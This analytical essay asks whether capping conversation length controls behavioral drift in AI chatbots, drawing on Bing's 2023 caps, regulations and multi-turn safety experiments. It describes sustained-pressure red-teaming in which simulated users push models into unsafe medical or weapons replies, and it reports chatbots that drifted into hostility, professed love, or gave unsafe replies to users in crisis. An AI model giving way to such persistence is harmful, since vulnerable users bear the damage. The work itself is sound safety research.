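# Capping Conversation Length as a Control for Behavioral Drift in AI Assistants

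## Limits on conversation length and the case for them

People talk to AI assistants in turns, each consisting of a user's message and the assistant's reply, and a conversation can continue for as long as the user likes. Assistants sometimes behave worse late in a long conversation than at its start. Their replies may become repetitive, hostile or infatuated, or may contain dangerous advice that they would have withheld earlier. One proposed remedy is a turn cap, a rule that ends every conversation after a fixed number of turns, whatever the topic. Microsoft tried this in February 2023 with the chatbot in its search engine, Bing, and this is probably still the clearest case of a large company using a turn cap to control bad behavior.

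### Bing's turn cap

At the start of that month, Microsoft announced that it was rebuilding Bing with technology from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and opened it to a limited group of testers. Odd transcripts soon followed. Fortune (2023) described exchanges in which the chatbot gave the year as 2022 and answered attempts to correct it with messages telling testers to change their attitude. The most famous exchange was a two-hour conversation with Roose. In *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) wrote in the New York Times that he had named Bing his favorite search engine only a week before, but had changed his mind after the chatbot produced messages declaring love for him. Fortune noted that other messages in the conversation said his spouse did not love him.

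Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* was mostly positive about the preview's first week, reporting that 71 percent of testers had given the AI answers a thumbs-up. But it also said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside the tone Microsoft had designed. One explanation it gave was that very long sessions can confuse the model about which question it is answering. Another was that the model sometimes takes on the user's tone, though Microsoft thought this required so much prompting that most people would never see it. A cap would limit confusion directly, since confusion comes from the amount of text, but it would limit mirroring only by giving users less room to type the prompts that cause it.

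On 17 February, Microsoft capped Bing chats at 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day. In its announcement, also headed *The new Bing & Edge*, the company supported the cap by reporting that the "vast majority" of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic, and clicking a broom icon cleared the old conversation.

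Both figures describe how people used Bing, so they help in estimating how much a cap would disrupt users but are of little use in estimating how much harm it would prevent. They also omit the share of conversations longer than 5 turns and shorter than 50 messages, which is 25 turns if Microsoft counted messages from both sides and 50 if it counted only the user's. The cap ended those conversations too, including the 15-question sessions in which Microsoft had first said the problems occurred. Neither post gave a rate of bad replies at any length.

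Microsoft began raising the limits the following week, to 6 turns per conversation and 60 per day. Its announcement, *The new Bing and Edge*, attributed the original cap to "a handful of cases" in which long chats had confused the model, and said that internal testing would not typically find such chats. Testers had meanwhile asked Microsoft to bring back longer conversations. The daily limit rose to 100 on 24 February, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns*, and the conversation limit had reached 8 by early March, according to gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*. On 8 March Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, announced limits of 10 turns per conversation and 120 per day in a tweet reproduced by Digital Trends (2023). The limits rose to 15 and 150 in mid-March, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per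 day*. They reached 20 and 200 at the end of March, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023), and 30 and 300 on 1 June, according to Okemwa's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023).

In three and a half months, Microsoft raised the cap from a third of the length at which it had noticed trouble to twice that length. Mehdi credited steady engineering progress, which is plausible because Microsoft was changing the model and the product throughout. Those changes also mean that each of these numbers was a judgment about one product in one month rather than a fact about chatbots in general.

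By September 2023, some Bing users wanted conversations of 40 or 50 turns for tasks such as writing research papers. Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's head of advertising and web services, replied that nobody reached the 30-turn limit. OnMSFT's *Microsoft executive says nobody hits the conversation limit of 30* (2023) reproduced a post in which he said the cap was by then "more of a bot throttling mechanism" and a reminder to start afresh when the topic changed. He added that detecting a change of topic automatically would have required an extra call to the model, which would have slowed Bing down.

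### Turns, context and resets

A *turn* is one user message and the assistant's reply to it, which is also how Microsoft counted. The *context* is the text the model reads before it writes a reply, usually the conversation so far plus instructions from the developer that the user does not see. Conversation length could affect the model's behavior only through the context, because its trained parameters do not change during a conversation. At turn 40, the context usually includes 39 earlier user messages and the model's 39 replies to them, good and bad.

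*Behavioral drift* is a shift during a conversation away from how an assistant's developer trained or instructed it to behave. A *reset* starts the conversation again with an empty context. Users could reset Bing by clicking the broom icon, while a turn cap forces a reset on anyone who wants to keep talking past the limit. Bing's first cap was five turns, so the model never had more than four earlier turns in its context when it replied, and the user's sixth message had to start a new conversation.

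Turns are a rough measure of how much context has accumulated, because a three-word message and a pasted forty-page contract each count as one turn. But anyone can count turns, and users can tell when they are nearing the limit.

Rules on length also differ in their unit. A limit per conversation forces a reset, while a limit per day restricts total use and doesn't affect the context of any one conversation unless the user reaches it midway. Microsoft had both, with 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day, so a tester could hold ten conversations in a row, each starting with a fresh context. A limit by clock time, such as two hours, treats very different contexts alike, because a user who sends a message every minute gets through 120 turns in that time and one who sends a message every six minutes gets through 20.

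What happens at the limit matters as much as the unit used to measure it. A hard stop ends the conversation, while a reminder interrupts it with a notice that the user can dismiss. If they do, the next reply comes from the same context as before, so a reminder can reduce drift only by persuading people to leave. Most of the limits that companies and governments have adopted since 2023 are reminders, and most of them are based on time.

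### Limits in force in 2026

ChatGPT has shown break reminders since August 2025. OpenAI introduced them in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), a post about healthy use. The pop-up pictured there contains a message that the user has been chatting a while, a question about whether it is a good time for a break, and a "Keep chatting" button. OpenAI said the reminders would appear during "long sessions", without giving a number of turns or minutes, and that it would keep adjusting when and how they appear. It presented them as a way to keep users in control of their time and did not link them to any decline in the model's behavior.

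Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, has gone much further for minors. Its head of safety engineering, Deniz Demir, told CNN in March 2026 that a new service for users under 18 "prohibits open-ended conversations". Straight Arrow's *Why some chatbots keep talking when they’ve stopped making sense* reported the statement alongside the case of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide in 2024 after interacting with a chatbot on the platform. The ban on open-ended conversations applies from the first message, whereas a turn cap would allow them up to a set length.

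California has two laws on the subject. The older one, SB 243, is the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default show a clear notice "at least every three hours for continuing companion chatbot interactions", reminding the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The rule does not require the chatbot to stop. The statute's wording covers continuing interactions and does not mention single conversations, so opening a new chat would not obviously restart the three-hour period. The law applies to systems capable of meeting a user's social needs and of sustaining a relationship over many interactions. It excludes bots used only for customer service, productivity or technical assistance, but the word "only" probably means that some general assistants are still covered.

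The newer law, SB 1119, does set limits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law will limit how long minors can use chatbots, require mental health resources inside the product, and require operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law. The legislature evidently wanted both a time limit that applies however the conversation is going and an alert that depends on what the teenager has written.

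China's rules also cover adults. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies published the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April 2026 (summarized in Latham & Watkins, 2026), and the measures took effect on 15 July. The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa provides a translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Article 18 requires providers to remind users to watch the time, in the dialogue or in a pop-up, after every two hours of continuous use. Regardless of how long a user has been on, a provider that finds signs of excessive dependence or addiction must also prominently remind the user that an AI service is generating the content. Article 14 requires a special mode for minors that includes time limits among its available settings, and it forbids offering minors virtual partners or relatives. Article 19 requires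 providers to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave and forbids them from prolonging the exchange to keep the user there.

The Chinese measures apply to services built on sustained emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, office assistants and study tools are exempt unless they involve such interaction. This scope reflects the purpose of the rules. Lawmakers in both places were worried about users becoming dependent on a chatbot or losing hours to it, which can happen even if every reply is impeccable. Such rules do not protect a programmer whose assistant has drifted after 200 turns of debugging, since that programmer does not need protection from dependence. The case for a turn cap as a control on drift therefore needs evidence that long contexts make models behave worse, which evidence that long sessions harm people does not provide.

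### OpenAI's statements on long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on 26 August, is the most direct statement on that point from a large developer. It says that the company's safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges and can be less reliable in long ones, because "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade". OpenAI's example is a user who mentions suicidal intent. The first time, ChatGPT may rightly refer the person to a hotline, but much later in a lengthy exchange it might give a reply that the safeguards should have prevented.

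This admission deserves weight because it goes against OpenAI's interest and OpenAI can look at far more conversations than anyone outside the company. But it is vague. OpenAI wrote "sometimes" and "may", and did not say how long a conversation must be before the trouble starts or how often it happens. The company already had break reminders and said it planned to make the safeguards hold up in long conversations, but it did not conclude that conversations should end sooner.

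Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), dated 27 October, reported progress and described a new test set of long conversations, based on real-world scenarios and chosen because they were likely to make the model fail. OpenAI estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in longer conversations. On hard conversations in which users asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide, it found that the October version of GPT-5 was safer and that its safety held up better as the conversations went on. Because the cases were deliberately hard, the error rate should be much lower in ordinary use. The 95 percent figure is less reassuring if it counts replies rather than whole conversations, since a 5 percent chance of failure at every reply would add up quickly over a long exchange.

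In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) mentioned new evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. In May, its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) discussed risk that becomes visible only gradually, as earlier messages change the meaning of a later request. It reported that safe-response performance in long single conversations had improved by 50 percent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16 percent in cases of harm to others. If the first figure means that the share of safe responses rose by half, that share was at most two thirds before the update, on scenarios built to be difficult. So seven months after the 95 percent estimate, OpenAI was still finding long conversations in which its models did badly, and it was still making large gains on them through training, without ending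 any conversation early.

### Five premises

The argument for a turn cap has to get from "assistants sometimes go wrong in long conversations" to "conversations should end after a fixed number of turns". It takes five premises:

1. Risk per turn rises with length.
2. Length causes the rise.
3. A reset removes the cause.
4. Users do not simply resume the same exchange.
5. Some cap prevents enough harm to justify what it costs.

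A defender of caps does not need premises 2, 3 and 4 to hold without exception. If length explains half of the rise, or if half of the users pick up where they left off, the cap loses part of its benefit, and premise 5 has to account for that loss. But if any of the first four premises fails completely, the cap has little benefit.

Premise 1 requires the *risk per turn*, the probability that the reply at a given turn is bad, to rise as a conversation goes on. If the risk per turn is flat, a long conversation still has more chances for something to go wrong, but splitting fifty turns into ten conversations of five doesn't change the expected number of bad replies. Microsoft's remark about 15 questions and OpenAI's about degrading safety training both suggest that the risk rises, but not how. It might climb steadily, jump after a certain point or level off early, and the right place for a cap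 is different in each case. If most of the rise happened in the first three turns, no tolerable cap would avoid it.

Premise 2 is harder to establish from company reports, because a two-hour conversation differs from a two-minute one in more than its length. The people who stay for two hours include the lonely, the distressed and those who are trying to break the chatbot. Microsoft thanked its testers for probing the limits of the service and mentioned a few two-hour sessions. If these users would get bad replies as readily at turn 3 as at turn 30, then length is only correlated with the bad replies, and a cap doesn't address their cause. Microsoft's observation about tone is an intermediate case, because the user's words cause the bad replies but it takes many of them. A cap might still help by ending the conversation before the user has written enough to cause bad replies, at least until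 users learn to do so in fewer turns.

Premise 3 is most plausible in the case of the broom icon. After a user clicked it, the model's next reply drew on nothing from the earlier conversation, so if accumulated text had caused the drift, the click removed the cause. This is less certain for assistants that keep a memory between chats. A reset also discards useful text. In August 2025, OpenAI gave the example of a person who expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another, where the model needs to know about the first to respond well. By May 2026 the company had built what it calls safety summaries, short factual notes that preserve warning signs a strict reset would delete and bring them into later conversations for a limited time.

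Premise 4 concerns people, who can easily get around a cap. Bing's rules did not stop testers from opening a new conversation and pasting in the last reply from the old one. Microsoft's usage figures predate the cap, so they don't measure how often this happened. Users can also switch to another service. Straight Arrow cited a report by 404 Media that people were leaving Character.AI because its safety changes had made the characters less compelling, and another by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism on a side industry of chatbots with fewer guardrails. Someone who reaches the cap on a careful service and continues on one with fewer guardrails may well end up worse off.

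The choice of cap has to rest on Premise 5, and Bing's history shows why that choice is difficult. A cap acts only on the conversations that reach it. The 5-turn cap stopped the long sessions that had gone wrong, but also a great many that had not, and testers were complaining within days. If Parakhin was right that nobody reached 30 turns, the 30-turn cap neither inconvenienced users nor prevented any failures. Whether a cap between the two would be useful depends on how many conversations it would end and how many of those were about to go bad, and Microsoft published neither figure.

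Besides interrupting searches, a cap would end some conversations with people in crisis. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, the more than 900 million weekly users it counted in February 2026 would include over 1.3 million such people. A failing safeguard does the most harm in long conversations with these users, so a cap could do the most good there. But a hard stop is also hardest to defend in those conversations, because it ends them at a turn fixed in advance, even when the assistant is responding well and steering the person toward help.

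## Risk per turn and risk per conversation

The first premise, that misbehavior rises with length, can mean at least three things: longer conversations contain more bad replies in total, a conversation is more likely to have gone wrong at some point the longer it continues, or the reply at turn 50 is more likely to be bad than the reply at turn 5. The first two hold for any assistant that keeps making occasional mistakes, even if its behavior never changes. The case for a cap needs the third, because only that one describes a rise in risk per turn.

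### Risk, hazard and survival

Let r(t) be the risk per turn at turn t, whatever happened earlier. The *hazard*, h(t), is the probability that the first bad reply comes at turn t, given that none has come before. *Survival*, S(t), is the probability that a conversation has had no bad reply by the end of turn t. A conversation has to get through every turn in order to survive, so

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)),

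and the *cumulative risk*, the probability of at least one bad reply by turn t, is 1 − S(t).

Risk per turn and hazard are equal at turn 1 but can differ widely afterwards, because r(t) includes conversations that have already failed and h(t) excludes them. *TAF-MED* (2026) reports on 4,000 three-turn conversations in which users said they meant to treat themselves. The share of unsafe replies was 26.4 percent at the first turn, 63.0 percent at the second and 53.1 percent at the third. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 1,565 first failed at turn 2, a hazard of 54 percent, and 224 of the remaining 1,350 first failed at turn 3, a hazard of 17 percent. Most of the unsafe third replies came in conversations that already had an unsafe reply. Overall, 71.6 percent of conversations had at least one unsafe reply, compared with the 87 percent expected from the three per-turn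 rates if failures were independent.

Researchers measure different quantities. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, had a language model play a persistent adversarial user and calculated the share of replies that a classifier judged safe at each point. They kept counting after the first unsafe reply, so one minus their safe-response rate is r(t). Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, started from a correct answer, applied up to eight adversarial follow-ups and recorded the round at which the model first abandoned that answer, which gives h(t). They treated conversations that stayed correct through all eight rounds as *censored*, meaning it is unknown whether the model would have abandoned its answer in a later round.

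For decisions about a cap, r(t) is usually more useful than the hazard, because people keep talking after a bad reply and later bad replies can hurt them too. The hazard matters more when a single failure does all the damage, as when a model gives out working instructions for a weapon.

### Why cumulative risk rises at a flat rate

Suppose each reply has a 0.2 percent chance of being bad, independently of the others. The chance of at least one bad reply is then 2 percent after 10 turns and 18 percent after 100, although the assistant is as reliable at the end as at the start. If the chance per reply is 5 percent, the more pessimistic reading of OpenAI's reliability estimate, the chance of at least one bad reply reaches 64 percent after 20 turns.

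Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this arithmetic to AI agents doing research-engineering tasks. The data fit fairly well with a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. This gives each agent a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. It also makes failure *memoryless*, meaning that an agent that has worked for an hour without failing is as likely to fail in the next minute as it was in the first. If a chatbot's failures were memoryless, resetting the conversation would not reduce its risk of failure.

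A survival curve can only fall, so a falling curve is not in itself evidence of drift. *One Battle After Another* (2025) tracked how many dialogue sessions remained active over up to 50 turns in a test of instruction following. The best models had lost half of their sessions by about turn 15, and the others by about turn 10. A constant 4.5 percent chance of a session ending at each turn would also halve the sessions by turn 15. Evidence that the risk changes during a conversation has to come from the shape of the curve. The common steep drops came at turns 4–5 and 11–12, which suggests an uneven risk but not a steadily rising one.

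Pooled hazards can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose half of all conversations carry a 10 percent risk at every turn, perhaps because the user is trying to break the chatbot, and the other half carry a 0.1 percent risk. The pooled hazard starts at about 5 percent. By turn 20 it has fallen to 1.3 percent because most of the risky conversations have failed and are no longer counted, although the risk has not changed in any conversation. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, notes that Ord has since concluded that agents' hazards do decline during a task, and proves that the fitted curves cannot rule out hazards that rise within every task. The risk per turn, r(t), avoids this problem if every conversation runs to its full length. In the example, it stays at about 5 percent. If risky users tend to leave early or stay late, r(t)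 is distorted as well.

### The average-rate condition

The sum of r(t) over a conversation is the expected number of bad replies, whether failures are independent or clustered. *TRACE* (2026) notes in a proof about multi-turn safety that this sum is also an upper limit on the cumulative risk.

Suppose a user wants T turns and the cap is N. Assume for now that the user makes up every lost turn in new conversations, and that the risk in each one starts again at r(1). Without the cap, the expected number of bad replies is r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T), or T times the average risk over all T turns. With the cap, the user holds T/N conversations, each with r(1) + … + r(N) expected bad replies, for a total of T times the average risk over the first N turns.

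T appears on both sides, so the cap helps only if the average risk per turn is lower over the first N turns than over the whole uncapped conversation. When conversations vary in length, the uncapped average is total bad replies divided by total turns, counting only conversations that would have passed the cap, because the cap doesn't affect shorter ones.

Three invented risk curves show how much this matters for a user who wants 100 turns under a cap of 10. The last two columns assume that turns fail independently.

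| Risk at turn t | Bad replies, no cap | Bad replies, cap of 10 | Chance of at least one, no cap | Chance of at least one, cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: 0.002 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 18% | 18% |
| Rising: 0.00004t | 0.202 | 0.022 | 18% | 2% |
| Falling: 0.02/t | 0.10 | 0.59 | 10% | 45% |

Without a cap, the flat and rising curves produce almost the same number of bad replies and the same share of failed conversations, so someone who knew only that 18 percent of 100-turn conversations go wrong could not tell which curve applied. Yet the cap prevents 89 percent of the bad replies if the curve is rising and none if it is flat. With the falling curve, longer conversations still fail more often, but the cap increases the number of bad replies more than fivefold because it makes users start new conversations more often, and the first turn is the riskiest.

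Risk does fall in some real settings. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, gave seven models harmful requests after they had completed between 0 and 20 ordinary tasks with software tools. All seven were safer after 20 tasks than at the start. Llama-3.3-70B acted safely in 23.6 percent of cases when the harmful request came first and in 61.9 percent when it came after 20 tasks, while the largest Gemma model went from 82.9 to 91.8 percent. Frequent resets would make these agents less safe. The earlier tasks were harmless, though, so the result may not apply to a user who presses the same harmful demand for 20 turns.

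Reliability engineers worked out a similar rule for machine parts in the 1960s. In *Adaptive Age Replacement*, a RAND memorandum for NASA, Fox (1966) wrote that replacing a part at a fixed age makes sense when a failure costs more than a planned replacement and the failure rate strictly increases with age. Denardo and Fox (1967), in *Nonoptimality of Planned Replacement in Intervals of Decreasing Failure Rate*, showed that scheduling the replacement at an age where the failure rate is falling cannot be optimal.

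Fox's condition on costs matters for chatbots too, but the average-rate condition leaves it out. Judged by bad replies alone, the best cap on the rising curve would be a single turn, which would cut the expected number to 0.004 but make conversation impossible. The average-rate condition can therefore show that a cap would fail, but choosing N also requires some value for what a reset destroys. Even a small loss can make a cap harmful. If the user spends the first turn of each new conversation explaining the problem again, 100 useful turns take 110 turns in 11 conversations, and on the flat curve the cap raises the expected bad replies from 0.20 to 0.22.

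The derivation also assumes that a capped conversation resembles the opening of an uncapped one. That may be wrong, since people who know they have ten turns may pack more into each message. Zhao found a related effect in four experiments on two open models. Asking for twice as many steps lowered average accuracy on the first steps, which the short and long versions of the task shared. Data on the first ten turns of long conversations may therefore be a poor guide to conversations capped at ten turns.

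### When users make up only some of the lost turns

Many users would give up some of the lost turns. If they make up a share s of them, someone who wanted T turns takes N + s(T − N), and the expected number of bad replies is that figure times the average risk over the first N turns. The reduction compared with no cap is then the sum of two parts:

Effect on drift = T × (average risk without the cap − average risk over the first N turns)

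Effect of reduced use = (1 − s) × (T − N) × average risk over the first N turns

If the same user, under the same cap, makes up half of the lost turns, 55 of the original 100 turns remain. On the flat curve, the expected number of bad replies falls from 0.20 to 0.11. All of that reduction comes from reduced use, and the user loses about 500 good replies for every bad one avoided. A daily limit that cut use by the same amount would work equally well. On the rising curve, the expected number of bad replies falls from 0.202 to 0.012, and about 95 percent of that reduction comes from limiting drift.

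With the falling curve, bad replies still rise, from 0.10 to 0.32, because the extra fresh starts add 0.48 and the reduced use removes only 0.26. If users replaced less than about 9 percent of the lost turns, the total would drop below 0.10, and the cap would seem to work even though it had made the average reply more dangerous.

A company that counts bad replies before and after introducing a cap will therefore combine the two effects. Dividing by the number of turns helps separate them. On the flat curve, the rate is 0.002 both before and after the cap. The comparison is fair only if the mix of users and requests stays the same, and a cap may well drive away the people with the most unusual requests first. Use that moves to another service also appears as reduced use in the company's data.

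### Risk that levels off and risk that jumps

Real hazard curves are less regular than these three. For instance, in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) found near-flat hazards in some models, an early spike in others, and both early and late peaks in a third group. Two other shapes matter for a cap.

In the first case, risk rises for a while and then levels off. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) asked models a question and then challenged the answer up to nine times without offering new evidence. It describes the results with two probabilities, p for switching from a right answer to a wrong one and q for switching back. Under this description, accuracy settles at q/(p + q) as the challenges continue. For GPT-4.1-nano on math problems, with the challenge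 "You are wrong", the paper estimates that accuracy falls from 31.5 percent at the first turn to 21.8 percent in the long run.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Drift No More?* using a different measure, the distance between a model's word predictions and those of a stronger reference model given the same conversation. This distance fluctuated around a stable level rather than continuing to grow. However, their synthetic test ran for only eight turns, and the distance does not measure how often a model gives harmful replies.

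If risk per turn levels off early in a conversation, a cap does little to reduce total risk unless it is short enough for users to notice. Suppose risk climbs by 0.0004 per turn to 0.002 at turn 5 and stays there. Over 100 turns, the expected number of bad replies is 0.196 without a cap, 0.192 with a cap of 50, 0.16 with a cap of 10, and 0.12 with a cap of 5. Each reset saves the same 0.004, whether it comes at turn 5 or turn 50, because it replaces five turns at 0.002 with the first five turns of a new conversation, when risk is still climbing.

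In the other shape, the model behaves well until something tips it into a bad state, and it stays there. Suppose the chance of tipping is 0.001 at every turn, and every reply from then on is bad. The hazard is constant, but r(t) rises almost linearly because more and more conversations have tipped. Over 100 turns, the expected number of bad replies is 4.9 without a cap and 0.55 with a cap of 10 turns. The chance of at least one bad reply is 9.5 percent in both cases. The cap therefore doesn't help if the first bad reply does the harm, but it helps a lot if the harm comes from a long run of them, such as hours of agreement with a delusion. Resetting right after the first bad reply would reduce the expected number further, to 0.10.

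How much a cap helps by ending a bad state depends on how long that state would have lasted without it. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) estimated this persistence in conversations built from existing test questions. On one set of harmful requests, three open models complied 67 percent of the time after complying with the previous request, and 10 percent of the time after refusing it. At 67 percent, a run of compliance lasts three turns on average, so a cap of 30 turns would seldom cut one short. By the same figures, a refusal makes the next refusal more likely, and a reset discards that effect too. Some of the persistence may come from the questions themselves, because the researchers placed similar ones next to each other. A model that refuses one question about a topic will probably refuse the next even in a fresh conversation.

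*DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models support people in crisis, contains an example of a more persistent failure. When a filter removed the model's text and left a blank reply, the next reply was also blank in 79 of 93 cases, compared with 33 of 2,433 after any other reply. The test software fed the blank back into the conversation, which helped to prolong the runs of blanks. But in Fable 5, the model the benchmark examined most closely, 143 of the 176 runs began at the first reply. No cap could prevent those, and every reset creates another first reply where a run could begin.

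## What experiments find as conversations grow longer

Testing premise 1 requires measuring the rate of bad replies at several points in a conversation. Most safety tests don't do this, because they score a single reply or give the whole conversation one verdict. Researchers who have tracked replies in order mostly used a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the human, because it is hard to recruit people for thousands of fifty-turn conversations. In several of these studies, replies got worse within the first few turns when the user kept pressuring the model. What happens later depends on the model, on the user's messages and, more than it should, on what the researchers counted as a failure.

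### Harmful replies under sustained pressure

Salmani and Lewis tested three models whose weights anyone can download: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. Each conversation opened with one of two harmful requests, either for specialized medical advice, such as dosing, that should come from a clinician, or for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of the same model then played a user who kept pursuing the original request. The researchers used no coded text, invented personas or other jailbreak techniques, so the pressure came mostly from persistence.

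They measure conversation length by *depth*, the position of a message. The opening request is at depth 0, the assistant's replies are at odd depths, and the user's later messages are at even ones. Depth 11 is therefore the sixth reply and depth 101 is the 51st, so their longest conversations ran for 51 turns.

They ran two experiments. In the short one, they generated two alternatives for every message, which produced a tree of 2,048 paths by depth 11, and they grew ten such trees for each model and request. Such a tree becomes unmanageable at greater depths, so in the long experiment they followed single paths to depth 101, with 2,500 conversations for each model and request. One classifier, Llama Guard 4, labeled every reply safe or unsafe. The table gives the share it labeled safe.

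| Model and request | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Risk per turn rose in all six rows, as premise 1 requires, but most of the rise came early. Averaged over the rows, the safe-response rate fell by 47 points over the five replies after the first (about 9 points per reply) and by another 19 points over the next 45 (about 0.4 points per reply). The curve resembles the case in which risk climbs and then levels off, except that risk keeps rising slowly. On this curve, Bing's original cap of five turns would end a conversation while risk was still rising steeply, while its later caps of 20 and 30 turns would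 end it well after the steep rise.

The figures also count against the idea that conversations become unsafe at a constant rate and never recover. If that were so, the average at the sixth reply would imply that more than 99 percent of replies were unsafe by the 51st, but the actual average was about 70 percent. Either some conversations return to safe replies or some stay safe much longer than others, and the averages are compatible with both.

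The reliability of the measured decline depends partly on the classifier. Salmani and Lewis used no human raters, and they warn that another judge might treat ambiguous refusals or general medical information differently. They add that a classifier that reads the whole conversation may react to its increasingly adversarial context. If so, some of the apparent decline came from changes in how the classifier scored responses, not from the assistant's behavior. Two requests are also too few to show how common the pattern is, and the models are small by 2026 standards.

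The researchers also do not claim that length alone produced the decline. The number of turns, the user's accumulated messages and the model's earlier replies all grew together, so the researchers describe the result as degradation under sustained persistence. They did not run long conversations with an undemanding user for comparison. The curve therefore applies to a user who repeats the same harmful demand for fifty turns, and may look very different for one who spends fifty turns planning a holiday.

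Larger models also get worse over a conversation when a vulnerable user keeps pressing them. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) built 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities, such as depression, mania and psychosis, with six aims, such as having a false belief confirmed or getting help with a risky plan. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user, instructed to stay in character while trying to draw out a safety failure. The nine chatbots tested included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The 810 conversations ran for up to ten turns, with a median of eight.

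Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged individual turns, scoring each from 1 to 10 for concerning behavior. On a sample of 488 ratings from 27 clinicians, its scores correlated with theirs at 0.49, while the clinicians' scores correlated with one another's at 0.41. The judge thus agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another, although neither correlation is high.

Concerning behavior increased with turn number. The increase was steeper when the simulated user showed signs of mania or psychosis, and more gradual for depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment. When the researchers grouped the conversations by the shape of their scores, they found four patterns. Some conversations barely changed, some worsened steadily, some jumped after the first turn and stayed high, and some worsened and then recovered. The average across these groups rises, but only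 the conversations that worsened steadily follow the pattern that best suits a cap. In a conversation that recovers, a reset could replace the safer later turns with another risky opening.

Scores varied at least as much between chatbots as between conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 as a target, on a scale where 1 is the best possible score, so a cap would have almost no room to improve it. Its average was still only 1.9 when GPT-5 was both user and judge. Newer versions generally scored better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

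The slope is hard to interpret because a conversation ended as soon as the model playing the user judged that the chatbot had failed. Conversations that ended this way finish on a high score, which steepens their individual trends, but the worst conversations are then missing from later turns, which lowers the average there. The direction of the overall result is probably right, since it also matches the jump between the first and second replies in *TAF-MED*'s medical conversations, but the rate of increase is less certain. The test also covers only ten turns, the range in which Salmani and Lewis's curve was steep.

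### When the first failure comes

Other researchers have measured the hazard, stopping at the first failure. Bogdanov and colleagues used a game in which the model's action is the outcome, so they didn't need a judge to rate its behavior. They adapted psychology's marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait and receive two. At each of 20 steps, the model could take one marshmallow and end the game or keep waiting for the larger reward. Taking it early counted as a failure to keep a commitment.

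The study covered 84,540 games with eight models, most of them small or from 2024 and 2025. The games varied in the role the model played (child, adult, senior or none), how much that role was supposed to want marshmallows, whether the model could see what others did, and whether it had to question itself before acting.

About 6 percent of the players took the marshmallow at the first step and about 18 percent did so at some point. After the first step, the hazard averaged roughly 0.7 percent per step, about a ninth of its opening value. This is the reverse of what premise 1 predicts, but the pooled figure hides large differences between models:

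- GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had low and nearly flat hazards.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had most of its risk in the first two or three steps.
- Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral Small had an early peak and then a second rise over roughly the last six steps.

The classes are loosely defined. Bogdanov and colleagues group Qwen3-235B with the near-flat models in one part of their analysis and with the early-peaking models in another.

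The second rise is the most informative of these results for premise 1, because mixing risky and safe conversations can only lower a pooled hazard over time. The hazard in Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral Small must therefore have increased within at least some games. However, every message told the model how many of the 20 minutes had passed, so a rise near the end could be a response to the time rather than to the growing context.

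For models with an early peak, a cap would do harm, as it would with the falling curve. The assigned role also affected failure. A model playing a child had 8.65 times the odds of failing at a given step as one playing an adult, and when the researchers removed the roles and cravings, nearly every game reached the end. A developer worried about this kind of failure would get more from changing the instructions than from shortening the game.

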